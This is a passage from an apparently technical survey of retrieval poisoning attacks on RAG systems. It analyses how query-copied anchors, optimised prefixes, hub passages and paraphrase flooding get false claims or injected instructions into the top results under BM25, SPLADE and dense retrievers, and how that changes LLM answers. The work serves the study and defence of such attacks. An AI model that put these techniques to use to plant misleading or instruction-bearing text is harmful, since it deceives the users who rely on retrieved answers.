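| SciFact, eight or more usable words | 162 | 10.6 | 19.9% | 39.5% | 39.7% | 89.5% |
| SciFact, all | 300 | 8.3 | 27.8% | 50.7% | 55.3% | 94.0% |
| NFCorpus, all | 323 | 2.5 | 80.5% | 84.8% | 97.4% | 90.1% |

Most NFCorpus queries are too short to test partial knowledge properly. Of these queries, 57.6% have at most two usable words, and 90.7% have at most four. Exposure with four words (90.1%) was almost the same as with the full query (91.0%). Only about thirty queries have more than four usable words, too few to say much about partial guesses.

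The share of the query that the words make up doesn't seem to be the only thing that matters. In the 138 shorter SciFact queries, two words made up about 37% of the query and gave an exposure of about 64% (both figures are calculated by subtraction). In the long SciFact queries, four words made up a similar share, about 40%, but exposure was 89.5%. This might be because far fewer clean passages contain four particular words than contain two, but the two groups of queries could also differ in other ways.

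These figures may be too high or too low for a real attacker. Every word in the test was correct, whereas an attacker guessing the question would include words the user never typed. However, a sensible guess would focus on the question's subject, and names and technical terms tend to be rare words with a high IDF. Sung and colleagues also tried giving the passages the query words with the highest IDF, but they treat this as a special case because choosing those words requires word counts from the clean store.

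The test also can't show what BM25 would do alone, because the hybrid merges BM25's ranking with LSA's, and either could have helped a planted passage reach the top ten. The overlap filter, which rejects passages that contain too many of the query's words, is also less effective against partial copies than full ones.

### Learned sparse retrievers

BM25 matches two texts only on the words they share. Learned sparse retrievers instead use a neural network to decide which words a text should match and how much each should count. SPLADE, the best-known family, gives every text a weight for every word in a language model's vocabulary. Most of the weights are zero, so the operator can still use a fast word index. But a passage about heart attacks might have a nonzero weight for "cardiac" without containing the word. Adding words this way is called *expansion*.

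Polyakov, Scells and Eickhoff (2026), in *Understanding Wacky Weights*, set out how the weights come about. At each position i in the text, the model produces a raw score h for every vocabulary word j. SPLADE sets negative scores to zero, takes a logarithm and keeps the highest result for each word:

wⱼ = maxᵢ ln(1 + max(0, hᵢⱼ))

The retrieval score, which *CASPER* (2025) also gives, multiplies the query's weight for each word by the passage's weight and adds up the products:

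s(q, d) = Σⱼ wⱼ(q) × wⱼ(d)

Repeating the question should help even less in SPLADE than in BM25. SPLADE keeps only the highest value for each word, so a second occurrence adds nothing unless its context produces a higher raw score than the first. Even then, the logarithm dampens the gain, so doubling a raw score from 5 to 10 raises the weight only from 1.79 to 2.40. However, Polyakov and colleagues also trained a version that adds up the values from every position, where a second copy of the question could nearly double the weights.

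The scoring formula also has no length penalty. Text after the copied question can add new weights, but it can lower the existing ones only indirectly, because the network reads the whole passage and may weight the question's words differently in a new context. An off-topic payload might therefore lower the passage's score even less than under BM25, or more if the context effect is strong.

Expansion could work for or against the attacker. Under BM25, clean passages that answer the question in different words score lower than a copy of the question, and expansion helps them. But a copied question is likely to produce much the same expansion as the query if the system uses the same network for both. The copy would then match the query on words that neither contains.

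Some of those words have no obvious connection to the text. Polyakov and colleagues cite an earlier example in which SPLADE-v2 expanded the query "androgen receptor define" with "is", "the", "for" and a comma, all with substantial weights. They call an expansion word "wacky" if it is unimportant in the documents that the query retrieves, and they measured how removing such words from queries affects search quality. The words contributed to search quality mainly on MS-MARCO, the collection used in training, and much less on other collections. SPLADE-v3 depended on them more than SPLADE-v2 did.

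Expansion makes visible word overlap a less reliable sign when checking a store for poisoned text. Both planted and clean passages could share few words with a query and still score well.

There seems to be no published poisoning test of SPLADE, so the sizes of these effects haven't been measured. The closest evidence concerns EPIC, an earlier model that also represents queries and documents as weights over a vocabulary. *ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether ranking models prefer a document that contains the query text to one that elaborates on the query. Most did, but EPIC did not. That gives some reason to expect a copied question to help less with learned sparse retrievers. But EPIC's behaviour may not carry over to SPLADE, and comparing documents in pairs doesn't show whether a planted passage would reach the top k.

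## Why poisoned text can lie closer to a query than clean text does

BM25 scores a copied question highly because it shares words with the query. A dense retriever compares vectors instead, so a planted passage has to be closer to the query than the clean passages are. Clean passages tend not to be very close, which often makes this easier. The question is short and asks for information, while a passage that answers it makes statements, is usually longer, and often covers other points. A planted passage can be made closer by including the question itself.

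### How far clean passages are from the query

Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, measured the gap on five sets of medical questions. For each question, they took the five nearest passages from a store of medical textbooks and measured the angle between each passage's vector and the question's. Vectors that point in the same direction have an angle of 0 degrees and a cosine of 1, while vectors at 90 degrees have a cosine of 0. The table gives the range of averages across the five sets. Its last column divides the clean passages' inner product with the query by the query's inner product with itself, the score a passage would get if its vector were identical to the query's.

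| Retriever | Angle to clean passages | Cosine | Share of the query's score with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (general text) | 69° to 72° | 0.31 to 0.36 | 15 to 28% |
| MedCPT (biomedical text) | 41° to 53° | 0.60 to 0.75 | 45 to 69% |

A passage at 71 degrees from a query can still be a successful search result. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) point out in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* that if vectors were spread evenly over all directions, the typical cosine between two of them would be about 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. For the common size of 768 entries, that is about 0.04, or 88 degrees. A passage at 71 degrees is therefore much closer than chance, but there is a lot of room for another passage to be closer.

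Angles are only comparable within one model, because some models place all texts close together, whether or not they are related. MedCPT's smaller angles therefore don't show that it found better answers.

Training probably explains part of the gap. Developers usually train the encoder to score a query's own passage above other passages, and it can do that while leaving an angle of 70 degrees between the embeddings of a question and its answer. Few of the competing passages are likely to repeat the question, so training would do little to push such text away from the query.

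### Adding a payload to a copied question

A bare copy of the question would have the same vector as the query, at least when the retriever uses one encoder for both. But the copy is useless to the attacker without a payload, and the payload moves the vector. Xian and colleagues argue that it moves it mostly sideways, a property they call *orthogonal augmentation*. If a text p is nearly at right angles to a query q, then

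f(q ⊕ p) = f(q) + v, with f(q) · v ≈ 0

where f is the encoder, ⊕ joins the two texts, and v is the change that p causes. The inner product with the query then stays almost the same:

f(q) · f(q ⊕ p) = f(q) · f(q) + f(q) · v ≈ ‖f(q)‖²

Cosine also divides by the length of the passage's vector, and v makes that vector longer. If r is the length of v divided by the length of f(q), then

cos = ‖f(q)‖² / (‖f(q)‖ × √(‖f(q)‖² + ‖v‖²)) = 1 / √(1 + r²)

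| r | Inner product, relative to a bare copy | Cosine | Angle to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0° |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 63° |
| 2.9 | 1 | 0.33 | 71° |
| 4 | 1 | 0.24 | 76° |

If the best clean passages are at 71 degrees from the query, the poisoned passage has a higher cosine similarity as long as v is less than about 2.9 times the length of f(q). The payload can therefore dominate the passage's vector, and the passage will still rank above the clean ones. At 48 degrees, a typical angle for MedCPT, the limit is about 1.1 times.

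Xian and colleagues tested the property by appending three sets of texts to documents from MedQA, a medical exam question set. The inner product with the query changed by at most about 4% with Contriever and 2% with MedCPT, which supports the claim. However, the paper's table lists positive changes in the inner product alongside average angles of 92 to 99 degrees between v and f(q). An angle above 90 degrees means a negative inner product, so the two columns can't both be signed values. If the changes are magnitudes, the added text lowered the score slightly.

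Texts on the same topic can still be orthogonal. Xian and colleagues found that two random batches of MedQA questions were about 70 degrees apart, although all of them were medical. The derivation also assumes that a single encoder handles both queries and passages. Some retrievers, such as DPR, encode them separately, so even a passage that only repeats the question may not have exactly the same embedding as the query.

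### Results on medical questions

Xian and colleagues then ran the attack in 225 combinations of three medical stores, three retrievers, five question sets and five kinds of payload. The payloads included invented personal details, invented diagnoses and false answers to unrelated trivia questions. Each poisoned passage was a question followed by a payload. The attack counted as a success if that question retrieved the passage in the top two. The table gives the range of success rates across stores and payloads.

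| Question set | Average length in tokens | MedCPT | SPECTER | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 177 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| MMLU-Med | 63 | 0.71–0.85 | 0.69–0.95 | 0.80–0.84 |
| MedMCQA | 26 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.63–0.92 | 0.61–0.68 |
| PubMedQA | 24 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.78–0.98 | 0.71–0.84 |
| BioASQ | 17 | 0.81–0.99 | 0.80–0.98 | 0.58–0.64 |

The success rates for first place were only slightly lower, so most poisoned passages that reached the top two ranked first. The paper suggests that the attack did well on PubMedQA because its questions are longer than the others, but it also reports that they average only 24 tokens. The attack almost never failed on MedQA, which does have long questions. Among the sets with shorter questions, length doesn't predict success well, except perhaps with Contriever.

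The Contriever results are also hard to reconcile with orthogonal augmentation. Clean passages for BioASQ questions scored only about 23% of the query's inner product with itself. If adding a payload changed a poisoned passage's score by only a few per cent, nearly all the poisoned passages should have reached the top two, but about 40% did not.

One explanation is that the payload does more damage when the question is short. The payloads printed in the paper are 23 to 30 words long, which is longer than a typical BioASQ question. Another explanation is that poisoned passages competed with each other. If the store held the passages for all 618 BioASQ questions, each with the same payload, similar questions could have retrieved one another's passages.

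The success rates for MedCPT and Contriever fit the second explanation. Of the 50 rates, 42 are identical to two decimals for StatPearls (about 300,000 clinical passages) and a two-million-passage sample of PubMed abstracts. This would be unlikely if clean passages had caused the failures, though a reporting error could also explain it.

To test how much the exact wording mattered, Xian and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the queries but left the poisoned passages unchanged, using the textbook store and three of the question sets. On MedQA, the attack's success rate stayed at 0.86 or higher. On MMLU-Med with MedCPT, the average over the five payloads fell from 0.82 to 0.65, and the lowest single result was 0.52. But on PubMedQA with Contriever, the average rose from 0.82 to 0.97, which is unexpected if an exact copy of the query is the best possible anchor. The paper describes the overall effect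 as a slight decrease, which is fair for most of the results but not for MMLU-Med.

### When copying the question fails

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that attackers did much worse. They planted one malicious passage per query, using 100 queries from each of 11 BEIR collections. Without an optimiser or a copied query, no malicious passage reached the top five in any collection. Putting the query in front of the passage brought gains they describe as modest, with a success rate of only about 20% on ArguAna, a collection of arguments.

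But Chang and colleagues ran a second test that used false answers to the target questions instead of instructions. This test follows the set-up of PoisonedRAG, and its results look much more like PoisonedRAG's.

| | Medical test (Xian) | Instruction test (Chang) | False-answer test (Chang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | About 23 to 30 words, unrelated to the question | About 60 words of instructions, unrelated to the question | A false answer to the question |
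| Retriever | MedCPT, SPECTER, Contriever | GTE-ModernBERT | Contriever |
| Store | Medical text | 11 BEIR collections | Natural Questions, MS-MARCO, HotpotQA |
| Places on the list | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Success, payload alone | – | 0% | 46 to 100% |
| Success, question and payload | 58 to 100% | About 20% on ArguAna | 97 to 100% |

The finding that unoptimised text is never retrieved therefore applies to payloads unrelated to the query. A false claim about tax shares a subject with a question about tax, but an instruction to ignore other sources does not. Without an anchor, the false answers reached the top five for 56% of Natural Questions queries, 46% of MS-MARCO queries and every HotpotQA query.

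Success also depends on the retriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine retrievers on the same 50 MS-MARCO queries, with toxic statements as the payload. The payload alone never reached the top ten with any retriever, which agrees with Chang and colleagues' findings. When they filled the rest of the passage with the query, success ranged from 31% with ANCE to 96% with Contriever. It was 33% with MiniLM, a small model that many applications use. Much of the early work on poisoning, including PoisonedRAG's main tests, used Contriever, so the high success rates reported there for copied questions may not apply to other models.

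Payload length probably explains some of the rest. For a mathematical proof, Chang and colleagues assume that an encoder represents a joined text as the average of its parts' vectors, weighted by text length. Suppose the payload's vector is at right angles to the query's and the two have equal magnitude. Then r, the sideways movement relative to the query's part of the vector, is the payload's length divided by the question's. A ten-word question with a 30-word payload is about 72 degrees from the query, roughly the same as Contriever's clean passages. With a 60-word payload, the angle is 81 degrees and the passage ranks below them.

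Real encoders are more complex than this because they read the whole text before producing a vector. Still, the calculation agrees with Tamber and Lin's result for BGE-base, where extra copies of the query made a random passage far more likely to be retrieved. It may also help explain the low figure for ArguAna, whose queries average 193 words. Chang and colleagues compared methods at equal prefix lengths, mostly 15 tokens or fewer, so the copied text was probably only a fragment of the query.

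Chang and colleagues' tests with AI agents also suggest that the payload matters more than the copied question. They planted emails in the Enron collection, a public archive of company email, and had agents built on GPT-4o search it. The agents often reworded the user's question before searching, but in four of the five attacks, an email that opened with the original question still reached the top five every time. In the fifth, the payload was a long instruction about how to write and forward emails, and the email reached the top five 56% of the time. Chang and colleagues attribute this lower rate to the low similarity between that payload and the query.

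No study has varied the payload, its length and the retriever one at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributes. The evidence is strongest for the payload's subject. A short false answer placed after a copied question reliably ranks in the top five, at least with Contriever, while a long, off-topic instruction often doesn't.

### Optimising the anchor for one query

An attacker who can compute the retriever's vectors can optimise a prefix instead of copying the question. Chang and colleagues optimise a short prefix for cosine, much as PoisonedRAG's white-box version optimises its anchor. The copied question is one possible prefix, so the best prefix of the same length scores at least as high. The payload moves a copied question sideways by v, and a well-chosen prefix can cancel part of that movement, which the copy can't. In one test, the payloads alone had cosines with the query of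 around −0.1, and a prefix optimised for a different payload raised them to as much as 0.76.

With three-token prefixes, the malicious passage reached the top five for 28% of queries on average across the 11 collections. Five tokens raised this to 63% and ten tokens to 94%. At ten tokens, MS-MARCO (74%) and ArguAna (78%) were the hardest collections to attack, and every attack succeeded on five others.

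Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between collections to how high the cut-off is. On NFCorpus the cut-off averaged about 0.64, and the attack never failed. On MS-MARCO it averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. The size of the collection made no visible difference.

Ben-Tov and Sharif's optimised passages ranked first for all 50 queries with each of the nine retrievers. With MiniLM, their average cosine similarity to the query was 0.97, compared with 0.62 for passages filled with copies of the query. Clean passages would rarely score as high as 0.97, so the attacker hardly needs to know what else is in the store.

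These numbers come from attackers with access to the model. Ben-Tov and Sharif assume white-box access, while Chang and colleagues need only the vectors that a commercial service returns, at an estimated cost of as little as $0.21 per query. In their tests, prefixes optimised on one Qwen model transferred easily to others in the family, but those optimised on the smallest Qwen model reached the top five results with OpenAI's model only 10% of the time.

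### One passage for many queries

A passage near one query is only useful when someone asks that question. To serve many queries, the attacker can maximise the average similarity to a sample of them. For the inner product, this is the same as maximising the similarity to a single average vector:

(1/n) × Σ f(qᵢ) · f(p) = ((1/n) × Σ f(qᵢ)) · f(p)

The objective therefore has one target, no matter how many queries it covers. If the queries are too varied for one passage to match, the attacker can cluster them and aim one passage at the centre of each cluster.

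It may seem that an average of many different questions would be close to none of them. But it only has to be closer than clean text. If n query vectors of equal length all have a cosine of c with each other, the cosine between each of them and their average is

√((1 + (n − 1) × c) / n)

If questions are 70 degrees apart, like the two batches from MedQA, c is about 0.34. The average of two such questions is 35 degrees from each, and the average of ten is 50 degrees from each. The angle never exceeds about 54 degrees, no matter how many questions are averaged. A passage located at the average would therefore outrank clean passages at 71 degrees for every one of the questions. Even if the questions were at right angles to each other, a single point could be within 71 degrees of nine of them.

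A *hub* is a point that is close to unusually many others. The calculation shows that hubs can exist in the space of vectors, but the attacker also needs a text whose vector is a hub, and the vectors of real questions aren't evenly spaced.

Zhong and colleagues were early to show, in 2023, that an optimiser can find text that lies closer to a query than clean text does. They optimised 50-token passages on training queries, planted them, and measured how often they appeared in the top 20 results for queries the attacker had not seen. Contriever-ms is Contriever with further training on MS-MARCO.

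| Retriever | Natural Questions, 1 passage | Natural Questions, 50 passages | MS-MARCO, 1 passage | MS-MARCO, 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 99.4% | 75.2% | 98.6% |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5% | 80.9% | 2.4% | 34.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 34.3% | 0.0% | 11.6% |
| DPR (trained on Natural Questions) | 0.0% | 18.8% | 0.1% | 13.9% |

A single passage in a store of millions reached the top 20 for most queries, but only with Contriever. The other models needed many more passages. With 500, exposure on Natural Questions was at least 50% for every retriever in the table. The passages also worked in other stores. Fifty passages optimised for Contriever on Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94% of the queries in a collection of financial questions. They hardly transferred between retrievers, with success below 0.5% even from Contriever to Contriever-ms. Li, Eustratiadis and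 Kanoulas reproduced the attack in 2025 and also found that it performed poorly against models other than the one it was optimised for.

Most of these passages contained no message. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the opening words as a false claim, exposure on Natural Questions with Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. Here too, the false claim pulls the passage's vector away from the target.

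Ben-Tov and Sharif raise a further problem with the 2023 results. The attack optimises a list of tokens, but an attacker can only publish text. When a retriever splits that text into tokens again, they may differ from the optimised list, which makes the passage less similar to the queries. The original evaluation used the optimised tokens directly, so it probably overstates how well the attack would work in practice.

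Their own method checks that the passage survives this step. They also chose a more realistic target: all queries about one subject, such as Harry Potter. They added ten poisoned passages to the 8.8 million in MS-MARCO. With six of the nine retrievers, poisoned text reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries, on average over eight subjects. Targeting MS-MARCO queries in general was much harder. With most models, a hundred passages reached the top ten for only 5 to 20% of queries.

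To see whether a better optimiser would help, the researchers also calculated the success of a hypothetical passage whose vector lies exactly at the centre of each cluster. For queries on a single subject, the real passages achieved most of that success with every model. The attack on these queries is therefore limited mainly by how they are spread out, and a better optimiser would add little.

Ben-Tov and Sharif reused their ten Harry Potter passages, unchanged, against a chat application that searched the seven novels with MiniLM. At least one passage reached the top three results for 65% of 20 new questions about the character. Without the optimised text, the same negative statement reached the top three for 5% of the questions, even though it was about the right subject.

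### Why some retrievers are easier to attack

Ben-Tov and Sharif report that the differences between models correlate with the spread of their vectors, the variety of the targeted queries and the similarity score.

Some models use only part of the available space, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine. This is called *anisotropy*. Among models that compare texts by cosine, the more anisotropic ones tended to be easier to attack. The formula for the average vector suggests this is because a high cosine c between unrelated queries brings their average closer to all of them.

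But clean passages are also closer to the query in an anisotropic model, so a poisoned passage's cosine has to be judged against those of other texts in the same model. In the single-query test, unrelated payloads had an average cosine with the query of 0.69 in E5, which is anisotropic, and 0.02 in MiniLM. If unrelated queries were as similar to each other as these payloads were to the query, a point at the centre of very many queries would have a cosine with each of about 0.83 in E5 and 0.13 in MiniLM. Passages filled with copies of the query, which often reached the top ten, averaged 0.88 in E5 and 0.62 in MiniLM. By this rough estimate, the centre's cosine is about three-quarters of the way from that of an unrelated text to that of a competitive one in E5, and less than a fifth of the way in MiniLM.

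The choice of similarity score matters because the inner product, unlike cosine similarity, depends on a vector's length as well as its direction. For a query vector of length 1, a clean passage of length 1 at 71 degrees scores 0.33. A planted passage at 80 degrees is further from the query in direction, but if its vector has length 2, it scores 0.35 and ranks higher. The extra length raises the planted passage's score for every query less than 90 degrees away, so a long vector can act as a hub without being near the centre of any cluster.

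Optimisers exploit the inner product's dependence on vector length. With Contriever, the optimised passages of Ben-Tov and Sharif had an average inner product of 3.45 with their target query, against 1.41 for passages filled with the query. Since a copy of the query already points in roughly the right direction, much of that gain must come from length, and they found unusually long vectors among the optimised passages. This does not work equally well with every model. With ANCE, which also uses the inner product, optimised passages scored 719, against 710 for passages filled with the query. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why long vectors are easy to reach in some models and hard in others.

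They conclude that inner-product models are more vulnerable, but that difference doesn't appear when the attacker only copies the query. In their single-query test, passages filled with the query reached the top ten 58% of the time on average with the four inner-product models and 55% with the five cosine models. Copying the query doesn't select for long vectors, so the passages lose less of their advantage under cosine, which ignores vector length. Similarly, when Zou and colleagues switched Contriever from inner product to cosine, only the optimised passages became much less effective.

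That switch is a cleaner test than comparing different models, which also differ in their training. Training clearly matters. Contriever and Contriever-ms both use the inner product, but a single passage from Zhong and colleagues was retrieved for 84.2% of Natural Questions queries with Contriever and 0.5% with Contriever-ms. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that retrievers are weaker on kinds of queries they didn't see in training, and Contriever's original training didn't include MS-MARCO. This can't be the whole explanation, because Contriever-ms didn't train on Natural Questions either. Ben-Tov and Sharif's stronger optimiser also found both versions highly vulnerable to attacks on a single subject, so Contriever-ms may have seemed robust partly because the earlier attack was weak.

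## Flooding the results with paraphrases

A single poisoned passage takes one place in the top k and leaves the others to clean text. An attacker can try to take more places by *flooding*, which means planting several versions of the passage that make the same false claim in different words. PoisonedRAG does this with five passages per question.

An attacker could also plant exact copies of one text, but an operator can easily find and delete those. Flooding differs from the attacks by Zhong and colleagues, which used passages covering many queries and needed only one of them to be retrieved for each query. In *distributed poisoning*, the language model needs to receive several planted texts together because each carries only part of the false claim, whereas a flooding variant makes the whole claim by itself.

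### How many variants get in

The best-scoring variant only has to beat the cut-off, but each further variant faces a higher bar. The j-th best poisoned passage already has j − 1 poisoned passages above it. It enters the top k only if at most k − j clean passages also score higher, so it must beat the clean passage ranked k − j + 1:

pⱼ > cₖ₋ⱼ₊₁

Here pⱼ is the j-th best poisoned score and cᵢ is the i-th best clean score. Suppose the attacker plants five variants in the running example, where k = 5 and the clean scores are 0.71, 0.69, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.65.

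| j | Variant's score | Clean score to beat | Enters the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.66 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.68 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.69 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.71 | No |

The language model receives four poisoned passages and one clean passage, which scores 0.71 and ranks fourth. The variant at 0.67 would have been retrieved if the attacker had planted it alone, as passage A was earlier. It is left out here because four better variants rank ahead of it, so it would have to score higher than the best clean passage, which is the one at 0.71.

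To fill the whole list, an attacker therefore needs k variants that all outscore the best clean passage, whereas a single variant has to beat only the k-th best. In this example, those two clean scores differ by just 0.06. Flooding is harder when clean scores are further apart. Against the more spread-out scores used earlier (0.85, 0.74, 0.65, 0.57 and 0.50), the same five variants take only three places.

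The size of a passage's advantage also matters more with several copies than with one. Passages A (0.67) and B (0.72) each pushed out the same clean passage when planted alone. Exact copies all have the same score, so they take every place that a higher-scoring clean passage doesn't hold. Three clean passages score above 0.67 and none above 0.72, so five copies of A take two of the five places, while five copies of B take them all.

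### What different wording costs and gains

Paraphrases of one text tend to score alike because a dense retriever gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. If the variants also share a query anchor, they have that wording in common too. Suppose a variant's vector has a cosine of c with the first variant's vector, and the part that differs is at right angles to the query. The variant's own cosine with the query is then

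cos(q, p′) = c × cos(q, p)

If the first variant scores 0.74, a paraphrase whose cosine similarity to it is 0.95 scores 0.70. The other scores in the table correspond to cosines of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.91. Under this assumption, variants score lower the more they differ from the first. In practice, some rewordings will move a passage closer to the query, and an attacker who can estimate the scores can keep those.

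Poisoned passages with varied wording can cover differently phrased queries. Suppose users ask a question in two ways, and the clean passages score the same for both. A poisoned passage scores 0.74 for the wording it copies and 0.64 for the other. Five passages that copy the first wording take every place in the results for it and none in the results for the second. If three copy the first wording and two copy the second, they take three places in the first list and two in the second. The attacker then reaches both groups of users but leaves some clean text in each list.

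*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how close such wordings are. The attacker doesn't know the users' queries, so a language model generates likely questions about a fact, and the attacker works some into a long false document. On BioASQ, the benchmark's real questions had an average cosine of 0.82 with the questions generated for the same fact, compared with 0.43 for the closest set generated for a different item. Guessed questions are therefore fairly close to the real ones, although a drop from 1 to 0.82 is large compared with the gaps between clean scores in the running example.

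A single passage can cover some of this variety. When Chen and colleagues generated the questions from the viewpoints of six kinds of user, from novice to expert, exposure rose from 74.2% to 80.3%. Covering every fact in a source document was much harder, and their final method reached the top five for 75.7% of queries when it targeted one fact but 40.2% when it targeted the whole document. Spreading the questions over several passages might avoid some of that loss, but the researchers didn't test this.

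Varied wording also helps an attacker get past filters that remove near-duplicates. In *CPA-RAG*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used several language models and prompts to write five passages per question. They report a repetition rate of 0.33 for their passages, compared with 0.63 for PoisonedRAG's black-box passages and 0.16 for natural text.

Varying the wording lost few top-five places in Li and colleagues' main test, which used Natural Questions with a k of five. With Contriever, their passages filled 95% of those places and PoisonedRAG's filled 96%. With ANCE, the figures were 89% and 96%. However, Li and colleagues had selected their passages using scores from Contriever, ANCE and a third retriever, DPR. When they used only DPR for the selection, their passages filled 80% of the places with Contriever and 77% with ANCE. An attacker who doesn't have the target retriever may therefore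 lose more places by varying the wording than the main result suggests.

### Planting more passages for one query

Sung and colleagues ran the hybrid-retriever test described earlier with three passages per query, as well as with one and five. The last column for each collection gives the share of queries that still had at least one relevant passage in the top ten.

| Poisoned passages | SciFact: exposure | SciFact: nDCG@10 | SciFact: relevant passage left | NFCorpus: exposure | NFCorpus: nDCG@10 | NFCorpus: relevant passage left |
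|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.465 | 66.3% | – | 0.267 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.328 | 64.7% | 88.9% | 0.230 | 60.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 0.232 | 59.3% | 90.7% | 0.186 | 57.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 0.183 | 54.7% | 91.0% | 0.160 | 55.1% |

On SciFact, the first passage lowers nDCG by 0.137, the next two by about 0.048 each, and the last two by about 0.025 each.

That decline mostly reflects how nDCG discounts lower ranks. A lone relevant passage keeps 0.63 of its first-place score with one poisoned passage above it, 0.43 with three and 0.36 with five. The measured scores on SciFact follow the same pattern, at 0.71, 0.50 and 0.39 of the clean score. The later poisoned passages were still being retrieved, since an average of 5.00 out of five reached the top ten at the largest budget.

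The NFCorpus results show that variants of one passage tend to succeed or fail together. A single passage missed the top ten for 11.1% of queries. If five passages had missed independently, at least one would have reached the top ten for more than 99.99% of queries, but the actual figure was 91.0%. When any of the five reached the top ten, about 4.6 did on average, compared with 4.22 across all queries.

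All five passages contained the same query and differed only in their payloads, so if ten clean passages outscored one of them, they usually outscored the rest. Passages with differently worded anchors might fail together less often, but this experiment didn't include any.

Flooding with five passages still left room for clean text because k was ten. The share of SciFact queries with no relevant passage in the list rose from 33.7% to 45.3%. For the other 54.7%, the list contained both relevant and poisoned text, so the outcome would depend on which the language model followed.

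### Poison meant for other queries

Passages written for other queries can also take places in the top-k results, as in Sung and colleagues' test, which planted five passages for every query at once. That added 1,500 poisoned passages to SciFact (22% of the enlarged store) and 1,615 to NFCorpus (31%).

| Collection and retriever | Poisoned passages in top ten: one query targeted | All queries targeted | Relevant passage left: one query targeted | All queries targeted |
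|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, BM25 | 5.00 | 6.22 | 74.0% | 55.0% |
| SciFact, LSA | 4.97 | 7.16 | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| SciFact, hybrid | 5.00 | 6.34 | 54.7% | 41.0% |
| NFCorpus, BM25 | 4.28 | 5.49 | 61.9% | 54.8% |
| NFCorpus, LSA | 3.64 | 7.23 | 49.8% | 32.8% |
| NFCorpus, hybrid | 4.22 | 6.22 | 55.1% | 52.0% |

Each query has only five poisoned passages of its own, so if more than five appear in its results, some must have been written for other queries. These take up places just as extra variants would, although their payloads may be unrelated to the question. The effect was largest with LSA, which gives similar vectors to texts on similar topics.

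On SciFact with BM25, poisoned passages aimed at other queries displaced more relevant evidence than the five aimed at the query itself. The share of queries that retrieved a relevant passage fell from 80.0% to 74.0% when the store contained only the query's own five poisoned passages, and to 55.0% when it also contained those for the other queries. Results from a store that contains poison for every test query may therefore overstate the effect of five passages on one query.

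With BM25 on NFCorpus, the share of queries whose own poisoned passages reached the top ten rose from 87.6% to 97.2% when poisoned passages for the other queries were also present. This is hard to explain, because adding passages cannot raise the rank of existing ones if the scores stay fixed. The paper describes keeping the clean store's word statistics, which should have kept the scores fixed. If the test recalculated those statistics instead, query words missing from the clean store would have begun to count toward the scores, which could explain the rise.

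### What repetition does to the answer

Poisoned passages that take more places in the list don't necessarily change more answers. Li and colleagues planted five passages per question from Natural Questions, using Contriever as the retriever and GPT-4o to write the answers. The table gives the attack success rates they report for different values of k, which help to separate places gained from answers changed.

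| Attack | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| CPA-RAG | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

At k = 1, the only passage in the prompt was almost always poisoned. At k = 5, 95 to 100% of the retrieved passages were poisoned. The language model received little or no clean text in either case, but it gave the attacker's answer more often at k = 5. Agreement between the passages may have made the claim more convincing. Five passages also gave the attacker five chances to include a persuasive one. At k = 10, about half of the passages were clean, and the attack's success rate fell.

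In tests on BioASQ with k = 5 and GPT-4o mini writing the answers, Chen and colleagues planted between one and five paraphrased variants of their false document. The attack success rate rose with each added variant, from 78.3% to 90.2% for attacks on a single fact and from 46.8% to 53.9% for attacks on a whole document.

These rates seem to count only queries for which poisoned text was retrieved. The single-fact rate of 78.3% is higher than the exposure of 75.7%, and the paper treats the rate as undefined when exposure is zero. On that reading, one passage succeeded for about 59% of all queries. Five passages succeeded for at least 68% if they reached the top five at least as often as one did, and possibly for more, since the extra variants may have raised exposure.

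The increase from 78.3% to 90.2% therefore comes mainly from what happened after retrieval. This result applies to variants that agree with each other. Chen and colleagues caution that they didn't test sets of poisoned documents that conflict or come from different sources.

Adding correct documents had the opposite effect. With one poisoned passage in the store, Chen and colleagues raised the number of documents that gave the right answer from one to five, and the attack's single-fact success rate fell from 78.3% to 63.0%. That drop of about 15 percentage points is larger than the gain of about 12 from four extra poisoned passages.

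### Whether variety itself persuades

*CPA-RAG* attributes part of its success to using several language models and prompts. To test this, Li and colleagues compared the full method with versions that used only one language model and with a version they call prompt-only. The places column gives the share of the top five passages that were poisoned, and the other columns give attack success rates.

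| Version | Places held, k = 5 | GPT-4o, k = 1 | GPT-4o, k = 5 | DeepSeek, k = 5 | Qwen-Max, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Qwen-Max only | 91% | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o only | 93% | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek only | 82% | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Prompt-only | 77% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

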